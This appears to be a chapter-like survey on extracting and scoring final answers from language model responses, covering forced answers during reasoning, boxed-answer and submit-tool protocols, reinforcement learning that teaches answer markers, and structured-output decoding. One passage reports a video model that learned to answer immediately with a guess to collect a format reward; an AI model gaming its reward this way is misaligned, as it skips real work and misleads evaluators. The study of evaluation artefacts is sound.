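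With partial traces from AIME, 94.5% of the weaker models' first correct immediate answers came only after the trace had stated the correct number. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% came before the trace had stated the answer, which suggests that the weaker models relied more on their own knowledge or on guessing. The AIME figure may be slightly high, because Cheng and colleagues counted any appearance of the correct number, even as an intermediate result. Still, the results suggest that a model asked to restate an answer mostly reads it from a finished response, but on multiple-choice tests can supply its own answer to an unfinished one.

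The study also shows that thinking mode should be off during regeneration, because otherwise the weaker models can finish the solution themselves. When they could continue reasoning on AIME, 88.1% of their first correct answers came before the trace had stated the correct number.

A model asked to state its answer again can give its usual answer without taking it from the response. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model that had to answer without reasoning gave its usual answer on 67% of questions. An evaluator could check for this by running the second prompt with the response removed. If the answers hardly change, the response contributed little.

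Hiding the question from the model that extracts the answer would also reduce the risk. *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (2025) did this with GPT-4o. On a multiple-choice test, though, the program would still have to give the extracting model the options.

### Forced answers partway through the reasoning

Researchers also use this technique to study how an answer develops. They cut off the model's thinking at some point, add the end-of-thinking token and an answer prefix, and record the model's answer. Scalena and colleagues used these forced answers to find the sentence at which a model's confidence jumps.

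Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence. This produces a sequence A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, in which A₀ is the answer with no reasoning and Aₙ the answer after all of it. The answer becomes stable after the last point where two neighbouring answers differ:

t* = max { i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁ }

On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the forced answer briefly changed and then changed back about three times per trace. Datta and colleagues therefore also used a smoothing rule, which accepts a new answer only after it has lasted for a set number of sentences. With a minimum of two, the answer sequence C, C, B, C, D, D becomes C, C, C, C, C, D. The single B disappears, and the change to D appears one sentence late.

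Qwen3-4B's answer changed during its reasoning on only 32% of questions. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. Its answer changed at least once on about half of the multiple-choice questions, but almost never when it was choosing between tools.

Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, looked for the first forced answer that matched the model's eventual one, and found that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after it, depending on the model. They describe the model as having committed to its answer at that point. But a model can reach an answer, leave it and return, so these percentages are an upper limit on how much reasoning comes after the answer becomes stable.

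Their other results show that treating a stable forced answer as final is risky. They tested two stopping rules on five models and five difficult benchmarks. Stopping after three identical forced answers in a row gave a wrong answer 64% of the time, and stopping when the model's confidence passed 0.95 gave a wrong answer 44% of the time. In 55% and 42% of these wrong cases, respectively, the model would have reached the correct answer if allowed to finish. The same risk applies when an evaluator regenerates an answer from a response that reached its token limit, because the model might have changed even a confident answer if it had continued.

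### Models that reason past a correct answer

Models can also move from a right answer to a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, forced an answer at every line break and counted traces in which some forced answer was correct but the final one was wrong, which they call "harmful overthinking". A Qwen3 model did this on 22.1% of questions in GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice science test, and on 33.3% in AIME 2025. If it had stopped at its first correct forced answer, its accuracy would have been 77.9% instead of 55.8% on GPQA, and 91.7% instead of 58.3% on AIME.

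No one could achieve those higher scores in practice, because finding the first correct answer requires the answer key. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped models after five identical forced answers instead, average accuracy on their image questions fell from 66.5% to 64.3%.

The count also gives the model credit for a correct answer at any step, even if the model later changes it. Qwen3's traces on GPQA averaged 125 steps, so a model wavering between four options had many chances to be counted as correct. Accepting a correct string anywhere in a response causes the same problem, except that here the model may not have written the answer down.

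Caldarella and colleagues argue that chance can't be the main explanation, because the problem was more common on questions without options (24% of solved questions) than on multiple-choice questions (11%), where lucky guesses are more likely. This is good evidence against pure guessing, but it doesn't show that the model had settled on the correct answer, which may have been one of several candidates it was still checking.

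### What forcing an answer changes

The unusual prompt used to force an answer can affect that answer. Caldarella and colleagues inserted the words "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", which is often false at that point. With a second wording, they got much the same ranking of questions by difficulty, though changing the wording made more difference than changing the random seed. Both wordings claim that the model has the answer, so comparing them doesn't show what a neutral request would produce.

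Cutting off the reasoning can also disturb the model regardless of what the missing text contained. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to intervene. Removing part of its reasoning changed many decisions, but replacing that part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more of them. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones, so the content did matter, but less than truncation alone had suggested.

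Some models don't give a usable answer when interrupted. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret words such as "some" and "or", dropped 1,163 traces from one Qwen3.5-9B model because each contained at least one invalid forced answer. Its results for that model cover only the remaining traces, which may not be typical.

Even a valid forced answer shows only that the model can produce that answer from the text so far. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses forced answers to find the point after which further reasoning is unnecessary, but treats whether the written steps caused the answer as a separate question. *Thought Anchors* (2025) forced an answer 100 times after each sentence and found that calculations shifted the answers most, but an earlier sentence, such as one choosing a method, may already have determined the calculation.

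*Reasoning Theater* (2026) paired forced answers with a monitor model that reads the same partial trace, to find out what a reader could know from the trace. The monitor can reply "N/A" if the text doesn't yet show which option the model has chosen. A forced answer can draw on the model's internal state as well as its words, so the model may give an answer before the monitor can identify one.

Reading the trace is a more direct way to find out which answers a model wrote than asking it to state its answer again. *CoTJudger* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to find every stated answer in the reasoning of 21 models on 896 questions. More than two candidate answers appeared in 3.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traces, 16.4% of gpt-oss-120b's and 63.6% of DeepSeek-R1's. A rule that takes the first stated answer is therefore much riskier for DeepSeek-R1 than for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

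## Agreeing in advance on what counts as final

Extraction rules, judge models and answer regeneration all start from a response the model has already written. An evaluator can also act earlier, by telling the model how to mark its final answer. A commitment protocol is a convention, fixed in advance, about which act by the model counts as that answer, such as writing a phrase, filling in a box or calling a tool. In Molfese and colleagues' tests, a format instruction made extraction rules agree more closely with human readers, but an instruction that only names a marker leaves much undecided.

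### What a protocol has to settle

The instruction "Put your final answer within `\boxed{}`" specifies which marker to use, but not where it may appear, whether it may appear twice, or whether a later one replaces an earlier one. It also omits what the evaluator will record if the marker is missing, and whether the model will be told of the problem and given another chance. Whoever writes the extraction program usually decides these points, and the model never sees the decision.

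The table shows how five protocols commonly work, although an evaluator can set any of them up differently.

| | Closing phrase | Box | Answer tags | Final-answer channel | Submit tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | words such as "Answer:" | `\boxed{}` | an opening and a closing tag | a message labelled "final" | a tool call containing the answer |
| Place | usually the last line | anywhere in the reply | anywhere in the reply | after the thinking | any step of the task |
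| Two markers | possible | possible | possible | normally one message | the first call usually ends the task |
| Revision | depends on whether the first or last match counts | usually allowed, since the last box counts | depends on the program | only within the message | only if the harness allows another call |
| No marker | no answer, or a fallback rule | no answer, or a fallback rule | no answer, or a fallback rule | no reply to grade | the task runs until it reaches a limit |
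| Model told of a failure | rarely | rarely | rarely | rarely | possible, because the harness can return an error |

A closing phrase is made of ordinary words, so a model can write it without giving its final answer, as in the thinking of the running example. A box or a pair of tags is less likely to appear by accident, though some models also box intermediate results.

The final-answer channel of the gpt-oss models doesn't show which part of the reply is the answer, so an evaluator who uses it usually needs a second marker inside it.

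A submit tool is a function the harness provides for handing in an answer. The answer arrives in a separate field, so the model can discuss other options in its text without confusing the grader. The harness can also reject an empty or malformed submission and ask for another. Evaluators should report what the rejection message reveals, because a model told that its answer is wrong, rather than badly formatted, gets a second attempt at the question. The protocol's weakness is that a model may state the right answer in its text but never call the tool.

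### A response with two boxes

In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell a question that lacks information from one that is too hard for them. Their prompt requires exactly one box, containing either an answer or a label for one of the two kinds of uncertainty. If a response has more than one box, their extraction program takes the last one. It finds the end of the box by matching braces.

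Suppose a model is working out the chance of rain over two days and writes, "The chance of a dry day is `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, so the chance of at least one wet day is `\boxed{\frac{3}{4}}`." The program goes to the last box and counts 1 for its opening brace. It adds 1 at every further opening brace and subtracts 1 at every closing brace:

| Text read so far | Count |
|---|---|
| `\boxed{` | 1 |
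| `\boxed{\frac{` | 2 |
| `\boxed{\frac{3}` | 1 |
| `\boxed{\frac{3}{` | 2 |
| `\boxed{\frac{3}{4}` | 1 |
| `\boxed{\frac{3}{4}}` | 0 |

The box ends when the count reaches 0, so the program returns `\frac{3}{4}`. A simpler pattern that stopped at the first closing brace would return `\frac{3`.

This response breaks the one-box rule, but the program still records the intended answer. If the model had boxed 3/4 and then added, "The chance of two dry days is `\boxed{\frac{1}{4}}`," the program would have recorded 1/4, because the last box would have held a side remark. Enforcing the rule strictly would make both responses invalid, which avoids the misreading but loses a clear answer.

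Evaluators also need a rule for responses that break off inside a box. If the first response stopped just before its last brace, the brace count would never reach 0. Ren and colleagues keep the end of the response for inspection when they can't recover a valid box. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) instead uses the last complete box for its strict score. For the unfinished response, that rule would return 1/2, an intermediate result in the first box.

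Evaluators who ask for a boxed answer still have many small decisions to make. The same study's more lenient scoring, for example, treats answer tags as a box, accepts boxes written with the wrong kind of bracket, and ignores the word "Answer:" inside a box. It counts a box that names two different options as wrong.

### How often models comply

In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) asked five reasoning models for boxed answers to difficult mathematics and science problems. They generated many responses per problem and counted the answers as votes. They also cut each response off three-quarters of the way through and had the model write the rest again. Extraction failed for 0.25% of the original responses and 0.42% of the rewritten ones. The highest failure rate for any combination of model and test was 4.14%.

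These rates probably understate how often the box was missing, because Iwase and colleagues counted a failure only when their program found neither a boxed answer nor a usable number elsewhere. Such fallbacks can hide many responses that don't follow the requested format. The GSM8K answer-extraction program in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) tries four formats, ending with any standalone number, and fails on fewer than 0.1% of responses. On a harder mathematics test, most of that study's extraction failures came from missing final boxes rather than trouble reading the mathematics.

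Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro and dropped a far larger share of responses, 17% on average. They asked each model for a short explanation, an option letter after "Answer:" and a confidence from 0 to 100. They also told models to express any doubt in words, and a judge model converted that wording into a second confidence score.

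Several differences explain the gap. Tao and colleagues needed three readable items from each response and dropped the response if any was missing. If each item failed independently 6% of the time, 17% of responses would be dropped. They also tested models as small as 0.6 billion parameters, and the smallest gave as many as 5,000 invalid responses to about 12,000 questions. Some of their reasoning models reached the token limit before answering, whereas Iwase and colleagues allowed 100,000 tokens. Other failures that Tao and colleagues list are empty responses, unexpected formats, and answers that the model implied but never stated.

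Stated confidence is a large part of the problem. Iwase and colleagues asked the same five models for a confidence score in a separate query and couldn't read 27.31% of the results. The failure rate was between 19% and 56% for three of the models and under 1% for the other two. Their program looked for a number only before the first closing parenthesis, so it found nothing in "(C) 80%". A model that reliably boxes its answers can therefore still fail a protocol that uses a program written for very short replies.

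Dropping unreadable responses can also distort accuracy. In Tao and colleagues' results, the small model Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 80.1% on MMLU-Pro, slightly above GPT-4.1's 79.1%, probably because it ran out of tokens on many hard questions and was scored only on the questions it finished. Counting the dropped responses as wrong would avoid this bias, but the score would then reflect both ability and compliance.

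Models sometimes fail to follow the answer format because of the prompt. *The Calibration Floor* (2026), a study of whether models improve their answers when they revise them, showed models a template with four hash signs and the word "answer" in angle brackets. Some models copied the placeholder instead of replacing it. Others ran out of tokens during the revision before they reached the marker. The grader silently marked both kinds of response wrong. The researchers replaced the placeholders with worked examples, asked for shorter revisions and raised the token limits. They also excluded any combination of model and task in which at least a quarter of the first or revised answers were unusable, which removed 2 of the 31 combinations.

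### How training teaches the marker

Many developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several responses to a problem, a program extracts each answer and rewards the correct ones, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. If the program reads only boxed answers, a correct answer outside a box receives no reward. Training then reinforces putting the answer in a box as well as getting it right.

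Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, write the measured accuracy as a product:

accuracy = q · u

Here q is the share of responses from which the program can extract an answer, and u is the share of those answers that are correct. Suppose a model solves 70% of problems but uses the marker in only 20% of its responses, equally often for right and wrong answers. It scores 14%. If training makes it always use the marker and solve 72% of problems, its score rises by 58 points, only two of which come from solving more problems.

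Chang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to give its GSM8K answers after four hash signs, and scored the responses in two ways. The strict program read only what followed the hash signs, while the lenient one took the last number in the response if it found no answer after them. Training raised the strict score by 64.3 points, from 11.1% to 75.4%, but raised the lenient score by only 4.6 points. Rewording the prompt, without any training, raised the original model's strict score to 54.4%.

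The researchers also dropped the marker requirement from the reward, so a correct answer earned credit wherever it appeared. The average strict gain over three training runs fell from 62.7 points to 7.3. This is good evidence that most of the original gain came from the marker requirement rather than better arithmetic.

The lenient program can misread responses too, so Chang and colleagues also had people judge the answers in 625 responses from three settings. In all three, the strict score rose by more than the improvement people found. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, people's judgments put the gain at 2 to 5 points, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 30. The human judgments confirm that the strict score exaggerated the improvement, but they can't show whether the answers improved at all.

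Strict scoring doesn't exaggerate the gains from training when the model already uses the expected answer marker. On a mathematics test where answers are usually boxed, three training runs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 2.2, 1.4 and 0.0 points under strict scoring, and 2.2, 1.4 and 0.4 points under lenient scoring.

### Re-scoring models that developers have released

Format learning could also make a model trained on mathematics seem better at other subjects. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, tested this on pairs of released models, each consisting of a base model and the version that developers trained from it by reinforcement learning. Lyu generated responses from both, then scored them with extraction programs from public code and with a new program that reads a stated answer whether or not it is in a box. The first method gives the reported gain and the second gives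 the gain in answers. Their difference is the format gain, and

format share = (reported gain − gain in answers) / reported gain

On a question about a runner's average speed, the base model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model puts B in a box. Both are right, but a program that reads only boxes gives credit only to the trained model. Over 500 questions from the same science test, that program reports a gain of 30.6 points, while Lyu's program reports 9.8. The difference of 20.8 points, or 68% of the larger gain, is due to format.

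Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests, the average reported gain was 22.5 points, but the gain in answers was 4.0 points, so format accounted for 82% of the reported gain. Among responses with a readable answer, a box appeared in 26.6% of the base models' responses and 58.3% of the trained models'. Asking for a box in the prompt lowered format's share only to 79%. The share was 77% when language models, instead of Lyu's program, read a sample of the responses.

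The 82% figure depends heavily on which programs Lyu compared. Most of the reported gain came from programs that look for a box first, and their developers don't use them on these three tests. With one that also reads letters in the text, the gain on the 500 science questions was only 1.0 point. Lyu's program missed some of the base model's answers to those questions, so even 9.8 points is probably too high. The study didn't reproduce any developer's published evaluation, so it doesn't show how much of a published gain comes from format.

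The result also didn't hold for the only larger pair of base and trained models with a gain to divide. In that pair, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a version trained by another method, format accounted for 2.1% of the gain, with a margin of error from −18.5% to 19.9%. The base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked to, and the trained model rarely used a box when not asked. The difference could come from the model's size, training method or base model, and one pair isn't enough to separate these causes.

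### The dispute over weak baselines

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores that seven popular papers on reinforcement learning reported for untrained models with scores from the models' developers and from standardised evaluations. Most of the papers had reported much lower scores. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in a better evaluation. The likely causes they named included answer format and parsing, sampling settings, token limits and the lack of worked examples in the prompt.

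*Spurious Rewards* reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test even when the rewards were random. Rewarding the format alone added 16.4 points, and rewarding correct answers added 28.8. The paper put the untrained model's score at 49%, but other evaluations put it at about 64%. Measured from 64%, the gain from random rewards would be about 6 points and the gain from the format reward about 1.

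But that subtraction isn't a fair test, because the trained and untrained scores come from different evaluations. A better evaluation might also have raised the trained model's score. Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to release their trained models and individual responses so that others could score both models in the same way, as Lyu later did with other models.

One of the criticised papers, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), includes its own test of the format explanation. Rewarding only the format improved a small Qwen model's score by about 29% on the same mathematics test and about 11% on average over several tests. This supports part of the criticism, but rewarding correct answers and training on a single well-chosen example each improved scores more than rewarding format alone.

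*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) found that format learning mostly happens early. For the first 15 training steps, a model rewarded only for format improved as fast as one rewarded for correct answers. The paper attributes about 85% of the improvement in this phase to format. The format-only model then barely improved, even after 100 steps. A gain from a short training run is therefore more likely to come mostly from format.

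The size of the effect also depends on the model and the test. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) compares a reward for being confident with a format-only reward. The format-only reward added between 0.2 and 7.6 points for three of the paper's models. The confidence reward generally did better, which is evidence that formatting alone doesn't explain its gains.

Rewarding the marker directly can also discourage useful work. *FrameThinker* (2025) trained a model that can request extra frames while it analyses a video, and at first gave a large reward for correct format. It removed this reward because the model soon learned to answer immediately, even with a guess, rather than risk a format error by requesting frames.

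### When a learned marker overrides the prompt

Training a model to use one answer marker can make it worse at using another. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B put its answer after four hash signs in 95.45% of responses when Chang and colleagues asked it to. They then trained the model in five separate runs with rewards for boxed answers. After four of the runs, it followed the request for hash signs in between 21% and 60% of responses and used a box in nearly all the others. After the fifth, it followed the request slightly more often than before training. Two other wordings of the request gave the same pattern.

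An evaluator who reads only the requested marker would record a large loss of ability in those four models. Accepting either marker avoids this, but a response may then contain two marked answers that disagree. Chang and colleagues trained another version of the model to use hash signs and gave it 500 harder problems. In 67 responses, it put the correct value in a box and a wrong one after the hash signs. In one case it derived −50 but wrote 50 after the hash signs. A protocol that accepts both markers therefore needs a rule for which one takes precedence, because a grader that accepts whichever is correct gives the model two attempts.

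## Requiring a structured output

A model may not box its answer when asked to, and training it to use one marker can make it fail to use another on request. An evaluator can instead use software to enforce a structured output, which is a response in a machine-readable format, most often JSON, where every value is in a named field. The grader then reads the answer from its field instead of searching through prose.

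### Schemas and constrained decoding

A JSON schema lists the fields an output must contain and the values each field may take. In the running example, an evaluator could require a text field called "reasoning", followed by an "answer" field limited to A, B, C and D. The model would then have to name an option instead of answering 51, which the extraction rules could not handle.

Evaluators can enforce a format more or less strictly. They can describe it in the prompt and rely on the model to comply. Many providers also offer a "JSON mode", which is meant to return valid JSON but doesn't enforce a particular schema. With function calling, the model fills in a function's arguments. Constrained decoding is the strictest method, because it blocks every token that would break the schema. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study* contrasts constrained decoding with systems that check the text afterwards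 and retry if it is invalid.

Constrained decoding changes p, the model's probability for each possible next token. It sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero, then scales up the others so that they add up to 1:

p′(token) = p(token) · 1[token is allowed] / Z

The bracketed term is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one, and Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose the model in the running example has finished reasoning and is about to fill in the answer field:

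| Next token | Original probability | Allowed | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.6 | no | 0 |
| A | 0.3 | yes | 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 |
| B | 0.1 | yes | 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 |

If the program samples from these probabilities, it now gets A three times out of four. B has also become more likely, although nothing in the reasoning supports it.

Masking one token at a time can also distort the probabilities of the valid answers, because it doesn't account for how likely each token is to lead to one. Suppose the schema allows only the answers 12 and 20, and the unconstrained model would write 12 with probability 10%, 13 with 50% and 20 with 40%. With masking, the model starts with 1 in 60% of cases, which the schema permits because 12 starts that way. It must then continue with 2, so it answers 12 in 60% of cases, although the unconstrained model was four times as likely to write 20 as 12.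 *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes methods that try to keep the original proportions among complete valid outputs, which would give 20 in 80% of cases. Doing this exactly takes too much computation, so these methods approximate it.

An evaluator should still check the output against the schema, because the software may not have applied the constraint. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) reports that the server software for gpt-oss-20b dropped the constraint and returned ordinary text with no error message.

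### Valid output with a wrong answer

A schema controls the form of an answer but not whether it is right. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry matched the required format, whether Ray only described the format in the prompt or also enforced it. But 91.5% of the entries were correct with the prompt alone, compared with 48.0% when Ray also enforced the format. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model wrote 180 minutes, which a calendar program would accept.

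In 102 of the 104 faulty entries under enforcement, only the duration was wrong. The size of the loss may therefore depend more on how this model filled in that one field than on constrained decoding in general.

In a broader test of three small models, Ray found that enforcing a schema raised valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. Outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. An evaluator who tracked only extraction failures would have seen a large improvement. However, the schema had room only for the answer, so the models could not write out their reasoning first.

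Making output valid may not improve accuracy much, even when it does no harm. On a function-calling benchmark, Verma found that enforcing a schema raised the share of Qwen3-8B's outputs that were valid from 84.5% to 100%, but the share that were correct rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Two other models already produced valid output every time, and enforcing the schema did not change their accuracy.

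A schema that allows only A, B, C or D forces a model to choose one of them even when it has no answer, much as scoring by option probabilities does. Adding a "no answer" value lets the model leave the question unanswered.

### An answer field that comes before the reasoning

A model writes from left to right and can't go back to change a field, so the order of the fields determines whether it reasons before it answers. If "answer" came first in the running example, the model might guess B and only then work out that 51 = 3 × 17. The file would then contain B as the answer and an argument for A as the reasoning. Or the model might invent an argument for B. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about prompts that ask for the conclusion first.

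*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the dispute over structured outputs. One of its tests, Last Letter, asks the model to join the last letters of four names. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every response, so it answered without reasoning first.

Leaving out the reasoning field can have the same effect. Fan (2026) gave GPT-4o 100 hard competition mathematics problems in *Capacity, Not Format*. It solved 56.3% when it reasoned in free text, 17.0% when the JSON format had only an answer field, and 58.7% when the format also had a reasoning field. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost little or nothing with the answer-only format. Fan requested that format in the prompt without enforcing it, so the Claude models may have reasoned before they wrote the JSON.

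### Unequal prompts in the first studies

Tam and colleagues compared free text with JSON and other formats on five models, using nine versions of each prompt. They concluded that format restrictions harm reasoning and that stricter ones generally do more harm. These are their results for four of the models on GSM8K's school mathematics problems:

| Model | Free text (%) | JSON requested, no schema (%) | JSON requested with a schema (%) | JSON parsing errors (%) |
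|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 | 0.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 | 22.8 |

Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors aren't the main cause of the losses. That is convincing for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lost 27 points with almost no parsing errors. But for Claude 3 Haiku, 60% of the JSON responses had parsing errors, which could account for most of its loss. Scores improved when the researchers had a model repair the faulty responses.

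Tam and colleagues' results also contain exceptions to the claim about strictness. GPT-4o-mini did better with an enforced schema than with the looser JSON mode on all three reasoning tests. On Last Letter, for example, it scored 86.1% with the schema, 76.0% with JSON mode and 83.1% with free text. On classification tasks, JSON mode was competitive with free text and sometimes better. They suggest that limiting the possible answers prevents some errors on these tasks.

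A rebuttal, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, soon came from dottxt, a company that works on structured generation and so has an interest in the outcome. Kurt objected that the free-text and JSON prompts differed. One JSON-mode prompt told LLaMA-3-8B that it must use "the tool", but named no tool, didn't mention JSON and listed no fields. Kurt wrote new prompts and repeated the three reasoning tests on this model. Structured output scored slightly higher than free text on each (78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%).

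These gaps are too small to show that structure helps. Last Letter has 150 test questions, so a gap of four percentage points is six questions. Kurt's schema also required an answer of exactly four letters, which rules out some wrong answers. But the reruns do show that the original JSON score on this test, below 10%, was largely due to the prompt. A later blog post, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, accepted Kurt's explanation for LLaMA-3-8B but didn't conclude that structured outputs are always harmless.

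Kurt also found that the free-text score depended heavily on extraction. On one set of Tam and colleagues' saved responses, a strict rule gave 35%, their extractor model gave 57%, and a looser set of rules gave 61%. Kurt wrote the looser rules after looking at the answers the strict one missed, so they may do less well on new responses.

### Separating the request from the enforcement

In an April 2026 study, Lee and colleagues measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open-weight and four closed models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The reasoning tests were MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles).

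For the open models, they compared each structured condition with free text, making 144 comparisons across six models, three tests, four formats and two decoding methods. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 of these and rose significantly in four. If format had no effect, about seven comparisons would be significant at their 5% threshold by chance, split between losses and gains, so chance could explain the four gains but not the 72 losses. Only seven of the 48 GPQA comparisons were significant, partly because that test has just 198 questions.

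Extraction errors made the mathematics losses look larger than they were. The average loss on MATH-500 was 10.1 points when a rule-based program scored the responses but 6.6 points when a judge model did, so about a third of the original figure came from the program's errors. The program missed many correct answers in structured responses, such as "10%" where the reference answer was 10. The judge accepted an answer that the program had rejected in 10.5% of Markdown responses but only 3.3% of free-text ones.

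Asking for the format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points. Enforcing it raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but lowered accuracy by a further 1.6 points on average.

The request alone does harm, possibly because it shortens the reasoning. Structured responses were shorter than free text 71% of the time, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Correct answers most often turned into wrong ones when the structured response was much shorter or much longer than the free-text one. Some answers would have changed anyway, because Lee and colleagues sampled one response per question at random.

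Three recent closed models became more accurate on average when asked for a structured output. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano each gained 2.5. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points. But when software enforced the format, GPT-5.4-nano lost 59.4 points on MATH-500 with XML, though it gained 2.2 with JSON. With XML enforced, it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field. Lee and colleagues suspect that its developers had trained it mainly on JSON.

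### Why forced function calling can be so costly

Fan's June 2026 study found the largest loss. GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, solved 60% of the hard math problems in free text, 51% in JSON mode, 34% when the prompt described a long JSON format, and 10% when the interface forced it to call a function.

When forced to call the function, GPT-4o-mini could not reason in free text as it normally would. It wrote only the function's arguments, so any working had to fit in those fields, and it used 328 tokens compared with 752 in free text. When the call was optional, it called the function in only eight of 100 responses and scored 57%. The larger GPT-4o often wrote out its reasoning and called the function in the same response, and also scored 57%, about the same as in free text. The 10% score with the forced call therefore measures what GPT-4o-mini can do with almost no room to reason.

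Fan claims more broadly that requiring structure does the most harm when a problem is already hard for the model. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 88.7% to 80.7% when it was asked for detailed prose, and to 52.5% when it was asked for the same content in the long JSON format. But 49% of the JSON responses reached the 2,048-token limit. With a limit of 8,192, the JSON score was 84.0%, so most of the loss came from truncation. GPT-4o-mini's JSON responses never reached the limit, and raising it hardly improved the score.

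Fan reports no extraction failures, but the extraction program took the last number in the response when it couldn't find the answer field. In a truncated response, that number could easily be an intermediate result.

The evidence that stronger models are unaffected is mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% with the long format in one experiment, but 60% and 63% when Fan repeated it. Fan attributes the fall to a change in the provider's system and keeps the original figure. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 AIME problems, but the difference was not statistically significant.

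### A proof that constraining the answer does no harm

In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, in *Constrained Decoding* (2026), proved that under certain conditions, constraining the answer can't lower expected accuracy. The proof follows from the masking formula. The model writes the correct answer as a sequence of T tokens, and masking divides the probability of each one by the total probability of the tokens allowed at that step. The probability of the whole answer becomes

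P′(correct) = P(correct) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

Each Z is at most 1, so dividing by their product never lowers the probability, and raises it if the software blocked any token the model might otherwise have written along the way. In the three-token example, the probability of A rose from 0.3 to 0.75.

The proof assumes that the prompt and the reasoning are the same with and without the constraint, and that the schema allows the correct answer. It also counts a correct answer as wrong if the grader can't extract it in the required format. In the three-token example, a person would read both 51 and A as option A, so the model would be right 90% of the time without the constraint and 75% with it. The proof reaches the opposite conclusion because it counts 51 as wrong.

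Much of the benefit Nguyen and colleagues measured came from making answers readable. The table shows results on GSM8K with a prompt that asked for JSON with a reasoning field and an answer field. Dividing accuracy by the share of readable responses gives accuracy among readable responses alone.

| Model | Readable without constraint (%) | Correct without constraint (%) | Correct among readable (%) | Correct with constraint (%) |
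|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 58.7 | 42.1 | 71.7 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.5 | 17.6 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.7 | 85.3 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 56.7 | 90.6 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 82.2 | 61.0 | 74.2 | 69.9 |

For four of these models, accuracy with the constraint is close to accuracy among the responses that were readable without it. The constraint seems to have recovered answers without making the models better at arithmetic. A lenient program could easily have read many of the responses counted as unreadable. For example, Nguyen and colleagues counted JSON inside a Markdown code block as a failure because the schema didn't allow it.

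Gains on Last Letter were larger when the schema also required exactly four letters. This rule raised Llama3-8B's score from 53.6% to 71.0% when the model reasoned in free text first. Some of the gain came from removing spaces between letters, but the rule also changed answers. In one response, the model listed the letters o, y, a and a, then stated that the final answer was "oya". The rule changed the output to "oyaa", which is correct but isn't what the model had stated. A grader that records "oyaa" measures what the model can produce with help from the schema.

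The guarantee doesn't cover the reasoning. A constraint that changes the reasoning as well as the answer can raise or lower accuracy. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally raised accuracy, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on AIME by 6.6 points.

### How far the studies are compatible

Most of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. Tam and colleagues mostly compared free text with JSON under different prompts, while Nguyen and colleagues' proof compares constrained with unconstrained decoding under the same prompt. Both can be right because asking for JSON can make a model reason worse, but once it has been asked, enforcing the format can still produce more readable answers.

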